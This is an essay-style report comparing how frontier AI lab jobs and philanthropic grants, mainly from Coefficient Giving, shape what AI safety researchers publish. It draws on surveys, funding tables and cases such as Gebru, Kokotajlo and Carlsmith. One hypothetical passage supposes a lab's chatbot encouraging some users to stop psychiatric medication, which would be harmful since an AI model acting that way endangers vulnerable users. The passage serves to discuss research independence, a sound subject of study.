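McCrabb and colleagues cite earlier surveys with broadly similar results.

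| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of health trials, in the 2021 study | Any of seven kinds of suppression, in one trial | 18% |
| Australian public health researchers | Suppression by a government funder within 5.5 years | 21% |
| Australian ecologists and conservation scientists | Suppression, mostly of internal communication and contact with the media | Government 34%, industry 30%, universities 5% |
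| Canadian federal scientists | A request to leave findings out of a report within five years | 24% |

The percentages are less similar than they look because they cover different periods. If each trial had an independent 18% risk of suppression, a researcher who ran five trials would have a 63% chance of experiencing it at least once. Real risks are not independent, since one difficult funder can interfere repeatedly, but a rate for a single trial should still be lower than a rate for five years of work.

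The ecologists' survey is the most relevant to company jobs because it compares employers. People in government and industry reported suppression at least six times as often as people in universities, as one would expect if the main danger comes from working for an organisation with a stake in the findings. But much of what they reported concerned the media and internal messages, and an employer has more reason to control who speaks to journalists on its behalf than to change a scientific paper.

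Delaying publication can matter as much as refusing it. McCrabb and colleagues cite an inquiry by Stephen Sedley, a former British judge, who found that Parliament had made a critical decision on minimum alcohol prices without key findings that the Department of Health had deliberately held back. An AI company's six-month embargo could have a similar effect if legislators voted on a bill during that time.

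These surveys do not show how often AI papers are suppressed. A health trial usually has a stated question and a measured outcome, so its author can tell when a funder wants a different answer. Many disputed AI papers summarized earlier research or discussed risks, and reasonable people can disagree about whether an edit improves such a paper. AI companies also employ the researchers whose papers they review, so they have more ways to pressure them than the funder of a single trial does. That suggests a higher suppression rate than in health research, but AI companies also publish many technical papers that nobody inside has reason to suppress, which would lower the rate.

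### What a survey of AI researchers would need to ask

Surveys in AI have tended to ask about related matters rather than about giving up freedom to publish. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports what machine learning researchers think of reviewing risky work, but not whether a reviewer ever changed the researchers' own papers. The interviews in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* covered too few people for a reliable estimate of how often this happens.

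McCrabb's seven questions would need little adaptation for AI. Researchers could report whether a company or foundation had delayed their latest paper, asked for different conclusions or discouraged them from presenting it. The survey would also have to ask about projects they never proposed because they expected a refusal, which McCrabb and colleagues did not cover. It should sample people rather than published papers, to reach authors whose work never came out. It would also need to include former employees, since the people most frustrated by review may have left, as Brundage did, though some may have signed agreements that make answering risky.

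## Pressure on researchers who depend on philanthropic grants

In the survey of health trials, no researcher funded only by philanthropy reported suppression, but the group was too small to show that foundations don't interfere with their grantees' work. For AI safety, the evidence comes from funders' published terms, estimates of who funds the field, and public arguments between grantees, critics and donors, mostly on internet forums.

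### What Coefficient Giving asks of its grantees

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient's staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures or another fund pays for them.

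Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* sets out the routine terms for organisations. It doesn't require grantees to submit papers for approval or show them to Coefficient before publication. Researchers don't have to name Coefficient as a funder, and can follow the disclosure norms of their field. The binding terms are in each grantee's award documents, so a particular grant could carry further conditions, and other AI safety funders may have different rules. But the page covers details as minor as thank-you notes, so it would probably mention a general right to approve papers if Coefficient had one.

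Coefficient Giving's grantees can announce their funding without clearance if they follow its publicity guidelines, which ask them to describe the money as "support" and not as an endorsement. The guidelines let Coefficient protect its reputation, one of the reasons companies give for reviewing papers, without reading the research.

Coefficient has more control over the project itself. Grantees must ask the programme officer, the staff member responsible for the grant, before making significant changes to the planned work. Most awards have a termination date, after which the grantee must return any money not yet spent or committed unless Coefficient agrees to an extension. Reporting rules vary, but programme officers mainly check progress through phone calls and direct requests for information. One of Coefficient's partner funds collects written reports for legal reasons, but these play no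 part in renewal decisions. A programme officer's view of a grantee therefore depends largely on conversations, which leave few records for outsiders to examine later.

Some funders make a written promise about academic freedom. In the Charles Koch Foundation's *Grant Agreement* (2021), a template for university centres, both sides agree that the academic freedom of the university and its staff is critical to the centre's success. A similar clause might help an AI safety researcher whose funder tried to interfere with a paper, but it would not oblige the funder to renew her grant.

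### Who pays for AI safety research

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants, estimates how much each funder gave to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The table shows the larger funders.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected 2026, $ million | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | Funded mainly by Tuna and Moskovitz |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | Mostly advises other donors |
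| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Funded by Jaan Tallinn |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Swiss non-profit that also makes investments |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | New in 2026, with money from several donors |

With several smaller funds included, Coefficient provided a little over 70% of the listed money in 2025. The figures are rough because some are guesses, some money is counted twice because one funder gave it through another, and Coefficient's total covers only the grants it made public. But Coefficient Giving acknowledged in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding, and that other donors could correct their blind spots. Many of its top grantees don't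 want most of their money to come from a single source, and Coefficient has sometimes offered to match other donors' gifts to help them.

If every estimate for 2026 came true, Coefficient's share would fall to about 56%. But the $1 billion estimate for Coefficient may be too high, because Alexander Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. If that giving stayed at $400 million while the other funders met their estimates, Coefficient's share would be about a third.

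Some of the new money would not make researchers more independent of AI companies. A researcher who turned to the OpenAI Foundation to avoid relying on Coefficient would depend on a funder that becomes richer when OpenAI does. Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, hopes for further large donations from people who made fortunes from AI, including Anthropic's co-founders. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (Lewars, 2026) discusses a possible windfall of more than $37 billion across all causes.

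The number of donors can also grow faster than the number of people who choose the grants. A recruitment post from Coefficient, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance, but whose money mostly has to pass through very few advisers. Coefficient itself advises more than 20 individual donors in the field.

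### The warnings over "Democratising Risk"

The best-known complaint about funding pressure concerns a paper on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argued that existing ways of studying these threats were "not yet fit for purpose" and might even increase harm. It focused on what it called the techno-utopian approach, which was influential in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy was one of the movement's main funders.

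Carla Zoe Cremer described the pre-publication review of a paper she wrote with Luke Kemp in a forum post (Cremer (2021), *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*). More than 20 people reviewed the paper, about half of them scholars whom she and Kemp had picked as likely sceptics, and the published text was version 28. Many reviewers were helpful. Others, often senior scholars, told the pair in private that people who criticised effective altruism's central figures could lose their funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer wrote that some of these reviewers tried to prevent publication, largely for this reason, and that she and Kemp lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" because of the disputes.

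Cremer did not name these scholars, explain how they tried to prevent publication, or report a threat from any funder. She wrote of the scholars' fears, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." Her account is therefore reasonable evidence that some senior researchers feared losing money, but weak evidence that they would have lost it. She also wrote that other people agreed with the paper but asked her not to name them. That would mean the fear was fairly widespread, though this also depends on her account.

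In her account, the pressure came from other researchers. If a funder supports a whole institution, one researcher's paper can put her colleagues' salaries at risk, or appear to. Her colleagues then have a reason to discourage her even if the funder would not mind.

Several funders replied under the post. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, said he was excited to fund in-depth criticism of its ideas. The head of EA Funds, which makes grants, said it was also interested in paying for critiques. Another grantmaker promised not to count the paper as a "black mark" against the authors or their institutions in his decisions. A commenter answering for Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had warned Cremer and Kemp "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and that he was glad they had published.

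These promises have some value because a funder caught breaking one would be embarrassed, but grant decisions are private, so a broken promise would be hard to detect. A 2023 post, *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, argued that such promises are difficult to trust when few deep critiques win funding and the grantmakers seem to share similar backgrounds and opinions. Critiques may also be rarely funded because few critics apply or because their proposals are weak. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without a count of applications. The post cites what happened to Cremer and Kemp, so it does not independently confirm their account.

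One commenter on Cremer's post thought the paper was poorly argued and that a researcher who consistently makes bad arguments should eventually lose her funding. But the commenter admitted that grantmakers who hold the dominant view may find it hard to tell a bad criticism from one that merely challenges that view. A researcher who is refused a grant also has difficulty telling which of the two was the reason.

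### The topics Good Ventures gave up

In June 2024, Berger announced in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024) that the foundation would stop funding a handful of areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and would not expand into new causes by default. Commenters said these areas included research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally.

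Moskovitz discussed his reasons in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*. He thought research on digital minds encouraged people to believe that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the Terminator films. His objection was to the work's effect on how people saw the field, not to its quality. He later wrote that he had not meant to argue against the research and hoped another donor would fund it.

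Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, described the policy as closer to a blacklist of "specific methods, associations or conclusions", based on an email he had received and what he had heard from others. Moskovitz replied that "broad strokes" had been necessary because he could not know every grantee but still felt responsible for them, "reputationally or otherwise". His reply is unusually direct evidence because it comes from the donor, but it concerns whole areas of work, not any particular paper.

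Habryka went further in a podcast episode, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. He said that from about mid-2023 or early 2024, a project had to be good and obviously unlikely to damage Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. If he is right, staff would have turned down some projects that Moskovitz would have approved. The hosts called the episode one-sided, and Open Philanthropy declined to take part but sent a written response. Habryka had dealt with the funder for years and had lost funding himself, so he is well informed but has a grievance.

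Moskovitz rejected the idea that he was mainly protecting his reputation. He said he wanted "agency over our grants" and did not want to discover he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. He is entitled to that control, since nobody owes a researcher money for a topic they don't want to support. But he also said that his apparent power came from the lack of other funders, and a researcher who cannot find another funder has to drop the topic whatever Moskovitz's motives are.

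In the same discussion, Moskovitz told Habryka that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. His statement is not independent confirmation of the effect, because he was relying on Habryka's impression of other people's feelings, apparently those of Open Philanthropy's staff.

Critics also complained that the foundation avoided politically conservative groups. Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy worked on AI governance, posted a reply (lukeprog (2024), in *lukeprog's Quick takes*). He confirmed in the comments that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy, though he called the boundaries fuzzy and said they might shift. He said other donors had millions of dollars available for such work, but his team had found only a few good opportunities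 after years of searching. A critic answered that the team missed most of the people who could do the work, partly because of its own and Good Ventures' earlier choices. Both could be right, because people who expect a funder to reject them are unlikely to apply. Fuzzy boundaries make this worse, since cautious applicants will also hold back proposals that might have been accepted.

### How renewal affects research without an editor

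A funder can influence research long before a grant comes up for renewal. In early 2025, Coefficient published a call for proposals in several areas of technical AI safety. According to Berger's letter, the call helped raise its technical safety funding from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Researchers who want this money have a strong reason to propose work in the listed areas. Coefficient says it aims to reduce worst-case risks from advanced AI, so a study of how much companies pay their data workers would be a poor fit. Berger recognised the danger of a funder that thinks it has all the answers and treats its grantees "almost like subcontractors".

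Once a grant begins, nobody at the funder edits the researcher's drafts, and she can publish what she likes. But as the grant nears its end, she needs more money, often from the same programme officer. She therefore has a reason to think about how the officer will react to her next paper while she is still deciding whether to write it.

Suppose a researcher expects an 80% chance that her grant will be renewed, and thinks that publishing a paper criticising the funder's favourite approach would reduce it to 70%. If there is no other funder, publishing raises her risk of losing her income from 20% to 30%. If a second funder would support her 60% of the time after a refusal, whatever the first funder thought, publishing raises her risk from 8% to 12%, an increase of four percentage points instead of ten. A second funder protects her much less if it copies the first one's judgements, as Lewars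 says smaller organisations usually do.

A researcher can drop a critical paper even if she is wrong about how her funder would react. The grant officer might admire the paper, but the researcher won't find out if she doesn't write it. Asking in advance would be awkward, and dropping the topic is easy. If she publishes the paper and then loses her grant for an unrelated reason, such as a smaller budget, her colleagues may blame the paper and avoid similar subjects.

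Lewars writes that he has attended strategy meetings in which organisations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He does not say whether any of them worked on AI safety, and much of his own work is in global health. He also discloses a conflict of interest, because he runs a donor advisory and a small fund that could benefit if donors spread their money more widely. Still, organisations that depend on one funder have an incentive to ask this question, and it would be surprising if they never did.

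### Whether this constrains researchers more than open review

In one respect, a grantee may be worse off than a researcher whose employer openly reviews papers. A company reviewer usually demands changes in a draft, an email or at least a meeting. Carlini could list the words that Google's lawyers wanted him to remove, and Gebru could ask who had objected to her paper. A grantee who drops a topic because she worries about renewal has no decision to appeal or record to leak.

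A researcher may learn little from having a grant application refused. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy, like most funders, declined the vast majority of opportunities it came across, for many different reasons. Moskovitz said he was withholding details of specific decisions because critics would use them as "additional attack surface area", in a remark quoted by a commenter on Habryka's podcast. A donor may find this sensible, but applicants have to guess which subjects are unwelcome. Because grants are short, they have to guess again every year or two, and with so few funders a wrong guess can end a project. If most of a field depends on one funder, these guesses can shape the whole field.

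There are also good reasons to think critics exaggerate the pressure. None of these accounts identifies a paper that an AI safety funder stopped or a grant that one refused because of a critical finding. Cremer and Kemp published their paper under their own names. Digital minds research lost one donor but still had others, including Longview, which runs a fund for it, and Macroscopic, which supports work on AI welfare.

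Habryka told Moskovitz publicly that the combined portfolio of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was "quite bad for the world". He also said, based mostly on informal conversations, that Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him for years from working on projects that would bring in other funders. In 2026 he announced Lightcone Commons, a programme intended to distribute grants from several donors, and Moskovitz provided part of its initial money. Moskovitz's funding is hard to reconcile with a permanent ban on critics, but Habryka is well known and had other backers, including Tallinn, so a junior researcher could not safely assume the same treatment. One critic of Good Ventures who commented on lukeprog's post agreed that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with people who criticised it, but guessed that this was much less true of Good Ventures.

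Grantees seem to be safer criticising AI companies than criticising effective altruism, working with the political right, or studying unusual subjects such as digital minds. Their complaints have mostly been about those three areas, and none of the complaints described here involves a study that found fault with a company's product. Some grantees have criticised frontier AI companies openly. Muehlhauser shared a list of examples because some people doubted that Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees often did so. The list can't be used to judge how common such criticism was, because a colleague had gathered cases that were easy to find, not a representative sample, and two of the people on it were journalists at an outlet that Open Philanthropy had never funded. Criticising the companies could become riskier if more of the field's money comes from donors whose wealth depends on them.

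## Company jobs and grants compared

Stern estimated how much salary biologists give up for freedom by comparing the offers that the same person received from different employers. A rougher version of his method is possible in AI because a few researchers have worked for both a large AI company and a donation-funded organisation. Comparing what each of them published in the two places at least controls for differences between researchers.

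### What people published before and after they moved

At Google, Timnit Gebru co-wrote papers urging developers to document their models and audit them before release. Google allowed these papers but tried to stop the parrots paper, which questioned the race to build ever larger models. In December 2021, a year after losing her job, she opened the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with funding from donors including the Ford and MacArthur foundations. DAIR has since helped run a project in which data labellers and content moderators report on their own working conditions, which companies' papers rarely cover. In 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper that linked the ambition to build artificial general intelligence to eugenics and attacked effective altruism. Google would have had obvious reasons to refuse such a paper, and Open Philanthropy would have had much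 more reason to object to it than Ford and MacArthur did.

Tom Cunningham changed subjects when he left OpenAI for METR. According to his METR staff profile, *Tom Cunningham*, he co-authored research at OpenAI on how people use ChatGPT, and now measures what AI systems can do and models how they might speed up their own development. The profile mentions no work on job losses, a subject on which OpenAI had reportedly become guarded. METR has different interests, and OpenAI kept the records of how people use ChatGPT. If OpenAI did hold back a study of AI's harm to the economy, Cunningham's departure did not make it public.

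Miles Brundage changed his subjects less after leaving OpenAI. He listed six areas he wanted to study, including regulation, economic effects and the governance of computing hardware, and noted that he had already published on all of them before and during his time there. He expected to differ from industry in his angle and in how quickly he shared his findings. In April 2020, while at OpenAI, he led a paper that recommended research into outside audits of AI systems. In 2026 he launched AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits for frontier labs. So OpenAI had let him make the general case for audits, but before it began selling access to its models, when it had little to lose.

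Daniel Kokotajlo's record is the most suggestive because he wrote publicly both before and after working at a company. In 2021 he posted a year-by-year scenario of AI progress up to 2026. He worked at OpenAI from 2022 to April 2024, and a year after leaving he and his colleagues at a small non-profit published *AI 2027*, a much more detailed scenario with two endings, one of which is human extinction. He published no well-known equivalent while at OpenAI. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reports his claims that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. OpenAI told Goldman that it considered rigorous debate about AI risks crucial. Kokotajlo may also have published less because OpenAI had hired him to do other work.

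Meyer reports that Suchir Balaji left OpenAI in August 2024 after nearly four years and by October had posted an analysis arguing that the company's use of copyrighted text might not count as fair use. He was not a grantee, but leaving the company was enough to let him publish on a subject that researchers at AI companies almost never cover.

### A move in the other direction

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, the largest AI safety funder, for Anthropic, a frontier lab. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he looks back on nearly seven years at the funder, where he wrote reports on whether AI systems might seek power or scheme against their developers. He also wrote a lot independently, mostly in his own time, and credits Open Philanthropy with accommodating this.

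Carlsmith settled the rules for his public writing before he started at Anthropic. The company must approve anything he publishes about his work there, which is helping design the character of its model, Claude. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also agreed to informally update the communications staff on his plans to write about AI. These rules are much looser than Twitter's or Google's review of papers.

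Carlsmith's essay is some evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism. He showed it to the communications staff of both organisations before posting it. He writes that the technology companies like Anthropic are building has a "double-digit" chance of destroying humanity's future, calls Anthropic's past use of secret non-disparagement agreements bad, and argues that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. After starting at Anthropic, he posted the transcript of a talk in December and a long essay on AI and philosophy in January 2026. But he published his criticisms of Anthropic before his first day, so a serious disagreement that arises while he works there would be a better test.

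Carlsmith expects some pressure that the written rules don't cover, including social pressure and the way readers treat the opinions of someone who works at an AI company. He wrote that he would see being unable to do roughly the public writing he wanted as a strong reason to leave. A well-known writer with other options can say this more easily than a junior engineer can. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi claims that labs, especially Anthropic, discourage their current staff from discussing extinction risk, mostly through cultural pressure but sometimes by withholding permission. His evidence is that the lab employees who give interviews about extinction risk tend to be former ones. This is consistent with his claim, but it would also happen if people who worry about extinction are more likely to resign.

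Some researchers expect to censor themselves without being asked. The day before he joined OpenAI in 2026, a METR researcher posted a list of opinions, many of them critical of the company, partly because he thought they might be hard to express later.

### What the moves can and cannot show

These are only a few people, and all of them chose to move. Researchers who are happy with a company's rules have no reason to leave over them, and grantees who drop a subject rarely announce it. The moves also happened in different periods. Gebru left Google two years before ChatGPT came out, while Carlsmith joined Anthropic during a commercial race.

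None of them is a typical grantee either. Carlsmith worked for the funder, Cunningham has a staff job at a non-profit, and Gebru, Brundage and Kokotajlo each helped start the organisation they went on to work for. They probably had more freedom while funded by donors than a junior researcher with a one-year grant would have.

Most people who left companies went on to criticise the companies or their plans more openly, which suggests that their employers had constrained them. But although they were freer to publish, the work described here includes no findings that a company had blocked, except those in the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, which had outside authors and used public sources. Confidentiality agreements and the loss of company data are likely reasons the other findings did not appear.

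### How many researchers work under each arrangement

Estimates of how many people do safety research at companies differ by a factor of about four. One count of organisations in 2025 found about 620 full-time-equivalent people in technical AI safety, about 90 of them at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. It found nearly 500 more in governance, policy and advocacy, very few of them at companies.

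The business intelligence firm Glass.ai found far more safety staff at the labs, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 column. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of the labs' more than 11,000 employees. It counted 119 at Anthropic, compared with 40 in the 2025 count.

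Much of the gap comes from differing definitions. Glass.ai counted anyone who might work on making AI safe to use, including temporary fellows and people who report bugs for a reward, while the 2025 count was meant to cover only research on the safety of advanced AI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told the columnist that the Glass.ai figures were too low, but declined to give their own. Anthropic said safety work was spread across its teams, which is plausible but makes its claim hard to check.

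If about 530 people do technical safety work outside the four big companies, the companies employ about 15% of all such workers on the narrow count and about 40% on the broad one. The 530 include university staff, employees of start-ups and about 50 people at Britain's government-funded AI Security Institute, so not all of them are grantees. Some organisations told the compiler that the count had missed many of their people or included too many. Neither estimate tries to cover everyone who studies bias or working conditions, so researchers like Gebru are mostly missing.

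### The two arrangements side by side

The table compares a job at a frontier lab with a grant from a large AI safety funder. Individual contracts and awards vary.

| | Job at a frontier lab | Philanthropic grant |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of topic | Managers assign staff time, usually with the company's interests in mind | The funder's priorities decide which proposals get money |
| Wording | Reviewers can demand edits | The funder seldom sees a draft |
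| Timing of release | Clearance or an embargo can hold up a paper | The researcher normally decides |
| Afterwards | Confidentiality and non-disparagement terms can outlast the job | The researcher needs a renewal or a new funder |
| Pay | A salary and often shares in the company | A salary for a fixed term, without shares |
| Computing power and model access | Unreleased models, user data and a large computing budget | Public models, plus whatever companies agree to share |
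| Alternative payers | Several labs compete for staff, but only the employer can clear a paper | One funder provides most of the money, though others are growing |
| Penalty for dissent | Dismissal, a stalled career or lost shares | A refusal, often without a clear reason |
| Visibility of suppression | Drafts, emails and contracts can leak | An abandoned idea usually leaves no record |

Pay can constrain company researchers even when nobody reviews their work. A reader commenting on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why Carlsmith was comfortable accepting Anthropic shares when he could lose huge sums if his own assessment of Claude suggested that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith had acknowledged the problem and planned to keep his spending low enough that he could afford to leave and to see the shares lose value. He also pointed out that people outside the labs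 can own AI shares. High pay can also make researchers more independent. A researcher who has saved several years' salary can resign over a blocked paper, while a grantee with three months of money left has to think about her next grant application.

Company researchers can also look for other employers. Jan Leike and John Schulman both left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, so a safety researcher who dislikes one lab's rules can try another lab. Moving helps more with her future papers than with one her old employer rejected, because she cannot take the employer's data or confidential results with her.

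Employees can object to a company's decisions without being punished and still fail to change them. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes two campaigns he ran as a research scientist there. He first emailed the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud to ask that the company stop working with American immigration enforcement, and none of them replied. He then opposed a military contract that did not rule out autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He posted a message in an internal channel calling on Google to stand with Anthropic, which was resisting similar demands from the Pentagon, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms. He doesn't report that Google punished him for this, but it signed the contract and he resigned.

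Turner also asked the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a non-profit, to support Anthropic publicly in its dispute with the Pentagon. The association's leaders told a conference audience that they would poll members on a statement, but neither the poll nor the statement appeared. They gave several reasons, including a lack of time and uncertainty about which principle to cite. This is Turner's account, and he warns that readers can't verify what he says about private conversations. It still suggests that an organisation can stay silent even when no company lawyers restrict what it says.

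### A finding that a lab's chatbot is unsafe

Suppose a researcher suspects that a frontier lab's chatbot encourages some people to stop taking psychiatric medication. She simulates 400 long conversations and finds that it does so in 12 of them, or 3%.

If she works for the lab, she first needs a manager to give her time for the study. She could then do much better research than an outsider, because she could search real conversations to check whether the 3% holds outside her simulation and ask engineers which part of the training caused it. The engineers might fix the chatbot within weeks.

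Publishing the result would be harder. A lawyer could object to "encourages" because a patient's family might quote it in court. The product team could ask her to wait until the fix is ready, and the communications staff might prefer to announce how much safer the new version is. Each request has a reasonable justification, but together they could turn a paper about a dangerous product into one about an improvement. If she posted the original without permission, the lab could fire her, and California's whistleblower law would probably not protect her.

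If she has a grant instead, she can run the same 400 conversations on the public version of the chatbot and publish the paper when she likes, with the product's name in the title. Her funder doesn't sell the chatbot, so it has little reason to object. But she can't find out how often this happens to real users. The lab could also dismiss her simulations as unrealistic, and it doesn't have to fix anything.

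A grantee would be most likely to run into trouble before the study began, because a funder that cares mainly about worst-case risks might turn down even a good proposal about medication. Once funded, though, she is much freer than the lab's employee to tell the public what she found.

### An argument that the main funder is mistaken

Suppose the researcher concludes that the largest AI safety funder is wasting money by giving short grants to hundreds of small groups. She thinks a few permanent institutes would achieve more, and writes an essay naming several grants she considers failures.

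A frontier lab has little reason to stop her. Under terms like Carlsmith's, she wouldn't need approval, because the essay isn't about her work at the company. Under stricter terms, a reviewer would check it for secrets and might worry about annoying a partner, but nothing in it would reduce sales or help someone sue. Her salary doesn't depend on the funder, though she might still hesitate if she hoped to start a non-profit one day.

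If a researcher depends on a grant, nobody can edit her essay criticising the funder or stop her from posting it. But the officer who recommended some of the grants she criticises may also decide whether to renew hers, and her colleagues may worry about their own salaries. Cremer and Kemp reported this kind of pressure from other scholars. The officer might welcome the criticism, as several funders said they would, but she has to decide whether to post the essay before she knows how the officer will react.

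Small changes to this example would reverse some of these incentives. If her essay argued that the funder trusts frontier labs too much and should pay for lawsuits against them, the lab's reviewers would care about it. If her grant came from a foundation with no stake in AI safety, as Gebru's did, she could criticise the main AI safety funder with little risk to her income. A researcher is most at risk from an employer or funder when her work embarrasses it, so neither a company job nor a grant is freer for every kind of research.

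### When a grantee needs a company's permission

Some grantees depend on a company as well as a funder. Anyone can test a released chatbot, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model, its training records or the logs of an accident, and a grant can't give investigators a right to that evidence. METR and Redwood Research needed OpenAI's cooperation to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI could redact what they published. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

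Suppose a researcher needs both a renewed grant and continued access to a lab's unreleased model. If each has an 80% chance and the two decisions are independent, her project has a 64% chance of continuing. If publishing a critical paper would cut her chance of keeping access to 70%, the project's chance would fall to 56%. The lab can therefore make publishing risky for her project even though it doesn't pay her. Another funder could replace the grant, but only the lab can give her access to its model.

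Companies can reduce this pressure by giving up control over publication. OpenAI assured Brundage that its offer of funding, computing credits and early access would involve no review of his work before publication. That would keep OpenAI from influencing the wording or timing of his work, but it could still decide not to renew its support. Researchers would have better protection if the company guaranteed access for a fixed term and could not end it because of an unfavourable finding than if it only promised not to review their drafts.

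Universities can also help pay for independence by employing academics who work part-time at a company. OpenAI's Economist in Residence programme brings academics, including Annie Liang of Northwestern University, onto the company's research team part-time to lead their own work. Academics with permanent posts still have a university salary if they lose a residency, but their freedom to publish depends on who has to approve papers that use OpenAI's data.

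Researchers do not need permission to study models that anyone can download, such as the DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR studied. But the most worrying behaviour may be in a model that its developer has not released.

### The case that companies constrain researchers more

An employer can control a researcher's income, her evidence and the release of her paper all at once. A funder usually controls only the income, and only until the grant ends. There is also more direct evidence of companies restricting what researchers say. Google ordered researchers to withdraw a paper, DeepMind embargoed others, and OpenAI's exit agreements barred former staff for life from criticising it. The complaints about AI safety funders include no example of a paper that a funder stopped. The Australian survey of ecologists is consistent with this difference.

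Defenders of company research can reply that these disputes involve a tiny fraction of thousands of papers, and that employees see things no outsider can. Goldman notes that Kokotajlo, despite his complaints about OpenAI, did not regret joining, because he had learned useful things there and thought he had probably done some good. Some of his former colleagues had moved to other teams where they could continue similar safety projects.

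This argument depends on how often company review stops or substantially weakens a paper about harm. Access to better evidence might easily be worth the restriction if this happened to one such paper in 100, but if it happened to one in four, the public would have good reason to distrust what companies publish about their own products.

### The case that grants constrain researchers more

A dominant funder can discourage research on a whole subject, a broader effect than removing a single paper through company review. The clearest example is research on digital minds, which Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024. A policy researcher who left OpenAI later that year thanked the company for supporting research that included digital sentience. Carlsmith lists the welfare of AI models among the kinds of work under way at Anthropic. At least two companies were therefore willing to pay for research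 that the main philanthropic donor had stopped funding.

China has almost no philanthropic funders for AI safety. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, independent work there has hardly any money, even though the country has 539 billionaires. The 2016 Charity Law puts charities under government supervision and requires them to work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Much of the work therefore falls to the state, a small number of academic positions and companies that sell safety as a service. A Chinese graduate who wants to study AI risk independently may never get to produce work that anyone could censor. The comparison is extreme, since Western researchers have several donors to choose from, but it supports the claim that the source of funding can matter more than internal review.

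Whether grants constrain researchers more than company jobs do depends on what happens to good proposals that the main funder declines. If most of them find money elsewhere, the funder's preferences affect only its own spending. But if most are abandoned, a funder can narrow the field more than a strict company reviewer can, even without reading drafts. Digital minds research kept other donors, which weakens the case that grants are more constraining. Funders could help answer this by following up with applicants they turned down, though they would still miss people who never applied.

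### How companies and funders can strengthen each other's influence

Company jobs and grants are becoming less separate, which complicates the comparison. Stan describes the next wave of AI safety money as dependent on AI companies going public. Anthropic had done so by late November 2026, when Chen posted *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. Chen names lab employees and the OpenAI Foundation among the field's funders whose money depends on AI companies, and suspects that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn also have much of their wealth in AI.

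Chen worries mainly about what would happen to grants if frontier labs lost 80% of their value. Suppose a donor has $10 billion, $6 billion of it in AI shares. That fall would leave her with $5.2 billion and probably much less to give away. A single research paper is very unlikely to cause such a crash, but the donor and the organisations that hope for her money still benefit when AI companies do well. Some of them might become slower to support research or campaigns that could seriously reduce the companies' profits.

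People also move between the two sides. Carlsmith went from a funder to a lab, Cunningham from a lab to the evaluator METR, and another METR researcher to OpenAI. These moves spread knowledge, and people who have worked inside a lab often make better critics of it. But a grantee who hopes for a lab job, or an employee who hopes for a grant, has a reason to avoid offending a future employer or funder.

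Shared money and staff do not prove that anyone has softened a finding, and donors with AI wealth may be unusually keen to reduce the risks they helped create. Some Anthropic staff want to give their money away for this reason. The claim that companies and funders reinforce each other depends on whether researchers who criticise AI companies later lose grants or access more often than similar researchers who don't. Funders and labs have the records to check this. An outside evaluator could begin by publishing every access request it makes and the company's answer.
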